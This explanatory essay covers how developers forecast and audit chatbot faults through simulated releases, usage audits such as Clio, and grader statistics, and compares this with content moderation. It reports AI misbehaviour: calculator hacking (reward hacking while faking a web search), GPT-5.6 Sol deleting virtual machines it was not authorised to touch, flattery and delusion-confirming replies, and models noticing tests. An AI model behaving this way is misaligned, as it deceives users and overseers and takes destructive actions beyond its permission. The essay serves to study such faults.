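Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the results.

Once the team had seen the outcomes, it found two mistakes. One was in the calculation that turned Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts, and correcting it made the older tests look better. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 in 100,000 instead of 267.7. This had made "no change" look like a much worse forecast than it was. The p-values for the three versions were:

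| Forecasts | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation fails to beat unchanged rates in every version. Its final result against Challenging Prompts has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues do not count it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

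The shorter accounts leave out most of this. In its blog post, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but doesn't mention the April revision or the failed hypothesis. It reports the simulation's advantage over a forecast of unchanged rates only for the categories that changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% success rate (12 of 13) and also omits the failed hypothesis.

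The 92% covers 13 large changes, of which four came with GPT-5.4 and nine with earlier releases that the team analysed in retrospect. The simulation got all four GPT-5.4 changes right, and the older tests got two. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wrongly attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study.

### The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking

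Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. A user might ask for 18% of 2,450, and the model would calculate the answer with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

When Williams and colleagues simulated the GPT-5.1 release afterwards, their automated audit found the fault, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance. The fault was fairly common, and it is the only significant new one they know of in these releases. Their audit found no new fault in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and they used that result to set a limit on how common an unnoticed fault could be. The limit assumes that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, and one success in hindsight is weak evidence for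 that.

Knowing about calculator hacking did not help OpenAI forecast its rate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast and more than three times GPT-5.2's rate.

An error like this can arise in two ways. The simulated environment may differ from the live product, or people may send the new model different messages from the ones they sent the old model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running an extra simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations:

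- environment error: r(5.4→5.4) compared with r(5.4)
- prefix error: r(5.4→5.2) compared with r(5.4→5.4)

In an invented example, a fault has an actual rate of 30. If GPT-5.4's simulated rate is 10 on its own prefixes and 8 on GPT-5.2's, the environment error is 3, the prefix error is 1.25 and the full error is 3.75. If the rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes were 15 instead, the two errors would partly cancel, and the full error would be 2.

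For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. That would be encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will type. Using more recent prefixes may also reduce the prefix error, since fault rates drift even during the life of a single model.

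OpenAI can check the environment before a release by simulating the model already in use on that model's own conversations and comparing the simulated fault rates with the real ones. A large gap for a particular fault would be a reason to distrust the next forecast of its rate.

### Does the model notice that it is being tested?

Replay is also meant to reduce evaluation awareness, and Williams and colleagues looked for signs of it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real or a test. Other copies read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. They looked for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

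| | Real use | Simulation | Prepared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The prepared tests were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the judge mistook for tests mostly involved homework or people trying out what the chatbot could do.

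GPT-5.2's remarks about being tested were even rarer in the simulation than in real use. An unnamed commenter on the forum post suggests that this is because tool errors and other surprises prompt such remarks, which would mean that GPT-5.2 encountered fewer surprises in the simulation.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, so the figures in the table don't cover a new model continuing from an older model's replies. A simulation before a real release would involve this, and the new model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

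### Simulated tools

OpenAI can replay an ordinary chat with little more than its text. A programming assistant's session is harder to replay, because it may include hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI also can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, because the model might do the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

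Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model supply the tools' results. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, and gave the second model four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical request could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool requests and their results
- read-only access to network services

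If the assistant asks to run a program, the second model can run it on the copy of the code and return the real output. If the assistant asks to upload a file, the second model writes a plausible confirmation without uploading anything.

GPT-5.4 judged the realism by trying to pick the real ending of a session from a real and a simulated one, shown in random order. With all four aids, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its fault rates were close to the real ones. That matters more than whether a judge can tell the endings apart.

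The result depends on which model is the judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied the release, reports that when the newer GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own simulated sessions, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. The original session also helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, and new faults may well appear in those cases.

### Forecasts for later models

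OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had trouble checking them. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies might break OpenAI's harassment rules, but called the method experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases. In July, the GPT-5.6 card said that OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real rates, and that it would make such checks a priority for future cards. Until OpenAI completes this comparison, which is the fifth step of its own method, nobody can hold the company to its forecasts.

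The GPT-5.6 card estimates harassment at 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is less than a sixth of the GPT-5.5 estimate, although OpenAI expected the two models to break its content rules about equally often overall. Much of the difference probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment.

OpenAI dealt with this problem by simulating both models with the new software and comparing the two simulations. It predicted that with Sol, forbidden sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unsafe responses about mental health would fall roughly 40%. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so either predicted change could be due to chance.

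OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to check the environment. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults, and several errors in the second group were too large to be chance. Sol showed no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this is less reassuring because the simulation of GPT-5.4 also showed very little of it.

One forecast has had some confirmation. OpenAI simulated Sol working on its employees' programming tasks and predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored how employees actually used Sol, it saw increases of a similar size. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't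 find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. The forecast had an advantage, however, because some of its prefixes came from employees already using a near-final version of Sol.

OpenAI repeated the exercise for its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

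### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's recent conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The participants got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let the organisers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. A few large errors pull both averages above the median of 1.5. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

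That is a respectable result for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, although the fault did not exist when people wrote those messages. The errors were much larger for six faults that tend to occur in long tasks with tools, such as false claims of finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have only one or two user messages, so such faults have few chances to appear.

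Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar faults rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealing uncertainty, one of these faults, roughly tripled, probably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the chain of thought expressed doubt.

### Users played by a model

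OpenAI's replay stops after one reply. If the new model praises the decision to quit blood pressure pills, the user might then ask about giving up insulin, but the simulation doesn't include that second question. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. Those estimates are averages over all kinds of conversation, though, so a fault that builds up slowly in a few long ones could easily go undetected.

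A second model can keep the conversation going by playing the user. OpenAI does this in tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI reports that 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in the mental health test followed its rules, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.5. In the self-harm test, the figure fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.6%. These percentages don't measure how often the models follow the rules in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult.

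OpenAI calls these simulated users realistic but doesn't publish a measurement of their realism with the results. It could use the same test it used for simulated tools, showing a judge a real person's next message beside one from the model and counting how often the judge mistakes the model's message for the real one.

Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates whole conversations to draw out serious misconduct, provides some indirect evidence. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat messages and ranked them by how often a judge found any fault. Eleven of these models also appear in published Petri results, and the two rankings order 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Invented conversations may be good enough to show which of two models behaves better. The agreement doesn't show that these conversations resemble real ones, since a careless model could do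 badly in both. Sheahan and Carroll are also unsure whether Petri's overall scores reflect serious misconduct or mostly everyday failings.

For now, replay is better for estimating how often a fault will occur, because it draws on conversations with real users. Model-played users are more useful for finding out whether a long conversation can go wrong at all.

### Replaying a prompt or code edit

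Every experiment so far compared one model with another, but many of the failures described earlier came from edits to a prompt or code. In principle the method extends easily to such edits. The developer keeps the model the same, has it answer each prefix once under the old prompt and once under the new, and compares r(new→old) with r(old→old). For the line "match the user's tone," this would show how thousands of real conversations change, including ones about subjects that nobody connected with tone.

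A prompt edit should be easier to simulate than a new model in some respects. The simulated replies with and without the edit share the same biases, which largely cancel when the two sets are compared, and one line is unlikely to change people's messages much. But Williams and colleagues tested only new models, so no results show how accurate a forecast for a prompt edit would be.

The old replies in each prefix could make the simulation understate the new line's effect. If the chatbot has been formal for ten turns, it may stay formal in the eleventh despite the new line. The developer can check for this by looking separately at prefixes that contain only a user's first message.

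To test a code edit by replay, the developer has to run the saved messages through the edited harness, as with a regression suite. This would probably have caught Grok's July 2025 failure, because a random sample of posts on X would have included some hostile threads.

Claude Code's deletion bug would have been harder to catch. The replay would have needed to reproduce the original hour-long pauses as well as the messages. Even then, a replay of one turn would have shown only the first deletion, which Anthropic intended.

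A simulated release would have been less certain to catch ChatGPT's flattering update. The flattery would have appeared throughout the simulated replies, but OpenAI's 20 categories don't include ordinary flattery, only related faults such as encouraging delusions or unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The automated audit would have had to flag it as a fault.

Some faults are too rare for replay to measure. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers can also edit a prompt far more often than they release a model, and few will want to pay for hundreds of thousands of replies each time they add a line. A few thousand would be enough to show a common change, such as a vaguer warning about the pills.

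## What do audits of real use reveal?

A simulation uses conversations that people had with the old version. Once the new version is live, the developer can examine complete conversations with it, as they ran on the real harness and servers. Such a usage audit avoids the mismatches between simulation and real use that make some forecasts inaccurate. But the developer still has to count rare faults accurately and work out which change caused them.

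### From a live conversation to a new test

Suppose a developer deploys the line "match the user's tone". The developer draws a random sample of conversations from the days before and after the change, because conversations that users rate or complain about aren't typical. Software removes account details, names and anything else that could identify the user.

A model then grades or clusters the conversations. Grading works well for known faults, such as approving of a plan to stop taking prescribed drugs. Clustering groups similar conversations and may reveal a fault that nobody had listed. Authorised staff check the flagged cases and discard the grader's mistakes, and the developer compares the rate of confirmed faults under the two versions. Each confirmed fault can become a new case in the regression suite, reworded to remove anything private.

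Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied much of this process to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this problem.

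Many of these conversations got worse as they went on. In one group, Claude kept agreeing that relatives, colleagues or governments were persecuting the user, over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. OpenAI's replay, which stops after one reply, would miss most of that escalation.

### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Reading private conversations is intrusive, and no company has enough staff to read millions of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to avoid both problems. For each conversation, a model answers a question such as "What is the user asking for?" The answer for the pill message might be "advice on stopping blood pressure medication". Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the lists using a standard method called k-means. This method picks a set of centres, assigns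 each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, or cluster.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model leaves private details out of its answer about each conversation.
- Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
- The model leaves private details out of the cluster summaries too.
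- Another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the time, so daily runs would cost roughly $18,000 a year.

Anthropic's Clio tool has been called Anthropic Insights since 24 August 2026, according to an update on *Clio* (2024), the blog post that introduced it. Anthropic (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. METR's sample included conversations from before and after a model release, which let it compare how much time different models saved users.

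Clusters help analysts find possible faults but are a poor way to count them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that a question such as "What did Claude do wrong?" will get an answer for every conversation, including those in which Claude did nothing wrong, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. The tool's prompt also slightly favours cluster descriptions that name harmful behaviour, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". This helps analysts find real harms but also produces more false alarms.

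Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. A cluster about medication that grows from 400 conversations to 500 after an update may have grown only because the tool drew its boundaries differently. In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. That error is small for measuring topics, but it is about 40 times the rate of the most common severe problem in the Claude.ai audit. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and clusters to see what each category contains.

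Mistakes are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations behind a cluster. Anthropic had them first test their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused the tool to make errors.

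### Why most flags can be wrong

Take a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages, and a grader that catches 90% of faulty replies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good ones. On a regression suite this grader would look excellent. On live traffic it produces:

- real faults: 10 × 0.90 = 9 flags
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100 flags

Only 9 of the 109 flags, or about 8%, mark real faults. Suppose an update then doubles the fault rate to 20 in 100,000. The grader flags 18 real faults and again about 100 good replies, 118 in total. Twice as many users are getting bad replies, but the number of flags has risen by only 8%. A count of this size typically varies by about ten from one sample to the next by chance alone, so the developer would have no reason to worry about the rise.

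The developer would need about 2.2 million messages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling using raw flags. With a perfect grader, about 240,000 from each would be enough.

As with a regression suite, a change in the false-alarm rate can look like a new fault, and on live traffic a tiny change is enough. A rise from 0.1% to 0.11% adds ten flags, slightly more than were added when the fault rate doubled.

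Human review removes most of this noise. If reviewers read every flag and make no mistakes, they confirm 9 faults before the update and 18 after it. The developer then needs about 260,000 messages per version, which produce roughly 600 flags in total. A service with 300 million messages a day would generate about 327,000 flags daily, so its staff could read only a random sample. Out of 1,000 flags from each version, they should confirm about 83 before the update and 153 after. Multiplying the confirmed share by the flag rate estimates how many real faults the grader catches.

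Having a second grader check what the first one flagged can reduce the amount left to read. In the table, which uses invented percentages, the second grader keeps 90% of the real faults and repeats 5% of the false alarms.

| Method | Flags per 100,000 before | Flags per 100,000 after the fault rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| First grader alone | 109 (9 real) | 118 (18 real) |
| First and second grader | 13 (8 real) | 21 (16 real) |
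| First grader and flawless human review | 9 (all real) | 18 (all real) |

The second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it repeated half of the first grader's false alarms, perhaps because both are versions of the same model, 58 flags would remain before the update and only 8 of them would be real.

Tamkin and colleagues looked for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag misuse by users, by comparing them with a second grader. They had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average score in each cluster of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, such as those for help with a CV or for Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. The classifiers had also missed many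 translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues assumed the model's score was correct for this comparison, but someone has to read examples to know which grader is wrong.

Using two graders can also save money. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a system that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. In the Claude.ai audit, the cheap first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. The rest never reached the stronger grader, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

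Sharma and colleagues also checked the stronger grader against human labels, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of the human rating. This gives less assurance about severe problems, because a moderate case rated severe still counts as agreement, and a few such errors could greatly inflate a rate as low as 0.076%.

For at least some faults, OpenAI's graders must raise far fewer false alarms than the grader in the example. Williams and colleagues report 4.6 extremist replies per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's real use. Even if all of those were false alarms, the grader would be wrongly flagging less than 0.005% of good replies. But the rate doesn't show how many of the flagged replies were actually extremist.

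### Fault rates that move while the model stays the same

Even with an accurate grader, a developer may blame the wrong change for a shift in fault rates. Williams and colleagues measured how much weekly fault rates varied while OpenAI kept the same model in ChatGPT, and compared that variation with the change from one model to the next. For the typical fault, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. The difference between models was larger only for the faults whose rates varied most.

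This does not show that changing the model matters less than other changes, because OpenAI was also updating the system prompt and making other adjustments during each deployment. A period labelled "GPT-5.2" may therefore cover several versions of the product. If harassment rose in the third week, a prompt edit might have caused it, and an audit should find that kind of regression. Without a record of the edits, the analyst would attribute the rise to natural variation.

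Some of the variation probably comes from chance. The study had about 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations from four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from a sample of that size, a fault with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would turn up two or three times a week, and a jump from two cases to four would be weak evidence that the fault had become more common.

The subjects people talk about can change too. In the Claude.ai audit, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem, compared with under 1% in software development. If a chatbot had a problem rate of 8% on relationships and 1% on everything else, and relationships grew from 5% to 10% of its conversations, its overall rate would rise from 1.35% to 1.70%. That is an increase of about a quarter with no change to the chatbot. Comparing rates within each subject would show no increase.

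Sharma and colleagues examined a year of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Moderate and severe problems became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They did not attribute the increase to the new models, because the kinds of people who submit feedback, or how much they trust AI, may also have changed.

A staged rollout makes the comparison easier if the developer randomly chooses who gets the new version first. The same week's news, holidays and homework then affect the requests to both versions, and the developer can compare the two versions' fault rates directly.

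For changes that reach everyone at once, an audit depends on the change log. These cases suggest that the log should contain:

- the old and new prompt text, model version, settings, harness code, tools, document collection and output filter
- the time each change began, each increase in the share of users who had it, and any rollback
- the users and products that received the change, and any experiments running at the same time
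- the version of the grader and the rules for choosing conversations, since changing either can move the measured rate

Auditors can't separate the effects of overlapping changes by date alone. Anthropic added Claude Code's word limits on the day it released Opus 4.7, for example. Ideally, the harness would label each conversation with the exact combination of components that produced it. The log also has to include the text the model received, because in Grok's July 2025 failure the model received retired instructions that were not in the approved prompt. Anthropic has built tools that make Claude Code's prompt changes easier to review and audit, but has given few details.

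### What ratings, complaints and A/B tests leave out

Ratings cost less than an audit, but they come only from users who choose to give them, and they measure whether the user liked the reply. OpenAI considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, as shown by the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

The Claude.ai study found the same pattern on another company's chatbot. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe problem got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may rate personal conversations more warmly in general, so this doesn't prove that they liked the problem itself. But a developer who looks for faults only in badly rated conversations will miss many of these problems.

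Ratings can even improve as a fault spreads. In an invented example, 80% of ratings for ordinary replies are positive, compared with 90% for replies that praise bad decisions. If an edit increases the second kind from 1% to 11% of rated replies, the overall share of positive ratings rises from 80.1% to 81.1%. The user who gave up blood pressure pills may have pressed thumbs-up before feeling any ill effects.

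Users often regret following an AI's advice only after the point when they would have rated the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and later told Claude "it wasn't me". They found signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Auditing single conversations also can't show what users do afterwards.

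Complaints come from people who notice a fault, dislike it and take the trouble to report it. They work well for faults that are obvious to the user, such as a programming assistant that forgets what it is doing. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with helping it find the Claude Code faults. But a user who gets a confident answer with the wrong dose may never know there is anything to report. Complaints also don't give a fault rate, because a hundred complaints could mean that a hundred users were affected or that a million were.

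An A/B test avoids some of these problems because the developer assigns users to versions at random and can measure what everyone in both groups does. But first-week usage is a poor measure of whether a chatbot's advice was sound, because someone who has become dependent on the chatbot will use it more. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show flattery in enough detail.

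The developer can add such a signal by running the audit's graders on both groups. This combines random assignment with a direct measure of the fault, but rare faults would still need a large test. The fault in the earlier example would require about 260,000 messages from each group, and people would have to review the flags.

### Conversations outside the audit

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can examine. OpenAI's study of its simulated releases excluded business accounts, temporary chats, users who had opted out, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. The Anthropic Insights pilot also excluded API traffic and the Team and Enterprise plans.

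An audit will miss a fault that occurs only in traffic it excludes. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's messages come from business accounts, and an edit to the provider's baseline rules clashes with instructions that many of those businesses add. The fault affects only business messages, at a rate of 50 in 100,000, so the true overall rate is 20 in 100,000. An audit of consumer accounts would estimate the rate as zero. Sampling ten times as many consumer conversations would make that estimate seem more certain, but it would still be wrong.

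The excluded conversations may well differ in subject too. People probably use temporary chats more often for embarrassing or sensitive questions, where a careless answer can do the most harm. One remedy for business customers is to audit their own logs and report faults to the provider.

Clio's privacy protections can hide faults in the conversations it examines. If an edit causes dangerous advice about one rare drug, Clio may drop the cluster because it contains too few conversations or accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Those investigations look mainly for users who break the rules, but a company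 looking for rare faults in its own chatbot would also have to choose between keeping these protections and finding rare cases.

Researchers disagree about how well the protections work. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published clusters, and they could not. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from synthetic medical chats, and they argue that Anthropic's audit did not rule out this risk.

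Stronger privacy protection usually leaves the developer with less detail, but removing it exposes users' secrets to more people. Where users have agreed to it, a reasonable compromise seems to be to grade a broad sample automatically and have people review a small number of flagged conversations. The developer should then publish what share of all traffic the sample could not include. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives that figure in these studies.

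The companies disclose much more about individual studies than about their routine audits. Williams and colleagues give the dates and approximate sample size for each model, and the lowest rate at which their search should have found a new fault. Anthropic has described using Clio both before the 2024 US elections and after the company launched a tool for operating computers that October. It also mentions regular audits of Clio's privacy protections.

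In these publications, neither company says how often it audits ordinary conversations for faults, how soon after a prompt edit it does so, or what fault rate would trigger a rollback. The measurement period for GPT-5.4 began seven days after release. That delay suited a study of forecasts, but on the same schedule, an audit of the flattering GPT-4o update would have started two days after OpenAI had finished withdrawing it.

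## Is a faulty chatbot harder to contain than harmful posts?

When an audit finds a fault in live conversations, users have already received bad replies, and more will receive them until the developer stops the fault. In The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, James Grimmelmann argues that chatbots produce so much content so quickly that things can "spiral out of control" in a way that content moderation controversies don't. Companies therefore need systems that let them react quickly and at scale.

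A faulty chatbot is usually easier to stop than harmful posts, because the developer controls the source of its messages. Content moderators have to find posts that break a platform's rules, then remove them or limit their reach. But a chatbot's fault can be much harder to notice than a harmful post, especially in private chats.

### One bad post and one bad reply

Suppose someone posts on a social network that people who feel well can stop taking their blood pressure pills. Elsewhere, a chatbot whose instructions now include the line "match the user's tone" gives a user the same advice in private.

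Thousands of people may post similar harmful advice for their own reasons, so deleting one post doesn't stop the next. A chatbot's replies, however, all come from one system, so a single edit to it can put the same advice into thousands of conversations overnight.

Harmful posts vary in wording, language and format, and some authors rephrase them to get past a filter. Faulty replies also vary in wording, but they share a cause. If the developer removes the line about tone that caused the faulty advice, that advice stops everywhere.

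Anyone who sees a harmful post can report it, but only one person sees a chatbot's private reply, and that person may like it. People mostly complain about what hurts them. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek cites a figure from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own content Meta had removed as from people who wanted someone else's content removed.

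A platform can delete a harmful post and search for copies, though screenshots remain. A developer can do the same with a public bot's replies. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. When a chatbot gives faulty advice in a private chat, the user has already read it and may have acted on it. Deleting it from the chat history wouldn't undo that, so the developer would have to find the affected users and send them a correction.

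Moderators also deal with very large numbers of posts. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed about 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or 0.5% of uploads. That is roughly 85,000 an hour. TikTok says it removed 94.4% of flagged content within 24 hours. If that applies to all the removals, about 10 million videos took longer.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). Social Media Today also reports that in the previous six months, TikTok took a median of 3.05 hours to act on users' reports of illegal hate speech. The results of outside checks look worse. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) describes an exercise in which 41 monitoring reporters sent several platforms 3,356 notices of suspected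 hate speech. The platforms reviewed 57.7% of the notices within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the reported content. The European Commission (2022) had earlier found that the share of notices reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4% in 2020 to 64.4% in 2022.

TikTok deals with a typical hate-speech report in less time than Grok's July 2025 fault lasted (16 hours) or ChatGPT's flattering update lasted (about five days). These times aren't directly comparable, because TikTok's is measured from a user's report and the other two from the release. Dealing with one report also leaves TikTok with others to handle, whereas xAI's shutdown stopped all of Grok's faulty replies at once.

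### One developer, many authors

That shutdown is the best argument against Grimmelmann's claim. A developer can stop a chatbot with one decision, without finding the bad replies, agreeing on a definition of hate speech or even knowing the cause. Fixing a bug also doesn't involve chasing people who open new accounts after a ban or change their spelling to get past a filter, as moderating posts does. To match the shutdown, a platform would have to block all new posts, and its users could still post the same things elsewhere.

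Moderation also fails at scale, for the same reason as chatbots. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, criticises the common view that moderation works like a court, applying rules to one post after another. She argues that the important decisions come earlier, when a company designs the system. For example, how the company words a rule, or how confident a classifier must be before it removes a post, affects millions of posts. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, asks what error rate is reasonable and which kind of error to prefer, since no platform can get every decision right.

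Her example is Facebook's ban on mask advertisements early in the pandemic, which also removed content from volunteers who were making masks. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022) also describes history videos that disappeared in a purge of Holocaust denial, and antiracist skinheads who were removed in an attempt to block racist ones. In each case, one widely applied rule was enough to cause the errors, without many moderators independently making the same mistake.

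*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a response to Douek, disputes her account of earlier scholarship. Her point about shared errors doesn't depend on that account, and the companies' own figures support it. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025. Automated decisions made up 93.8% of its enforcement, and TikTok claimed they were 97.6% accurate. At that accuracy, about 2.5 million automated decisions were wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision on Facebook, the share of enforcement decisions that were correct, at around 91%.

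Meta has also had a problem much like a faulty chatbot update. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during "a very brief period" in late 2025. Meta's totals for the previous quarter were 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale in The Post Millennial. Together that is about 570,000 a day, so if the normal rate was similar in the next quarter, the bug added at least that many for each day it lasted. Meta doesn't say how long the bug lasted.

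Grimmelmann's contrast therefore works for a dispute over whether one post should stay up, which rarely gets out of hand by itself, but not for a fault in the moderation system. The harms still differ, because a faulty moderation system removes or leaves up what people have written, while a faulty chatbot writes something new.

### Nine days of Grok images

The counterargument assumes that a company will stop its chatbot if it can. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that the bot posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. A researcher cited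 in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day.

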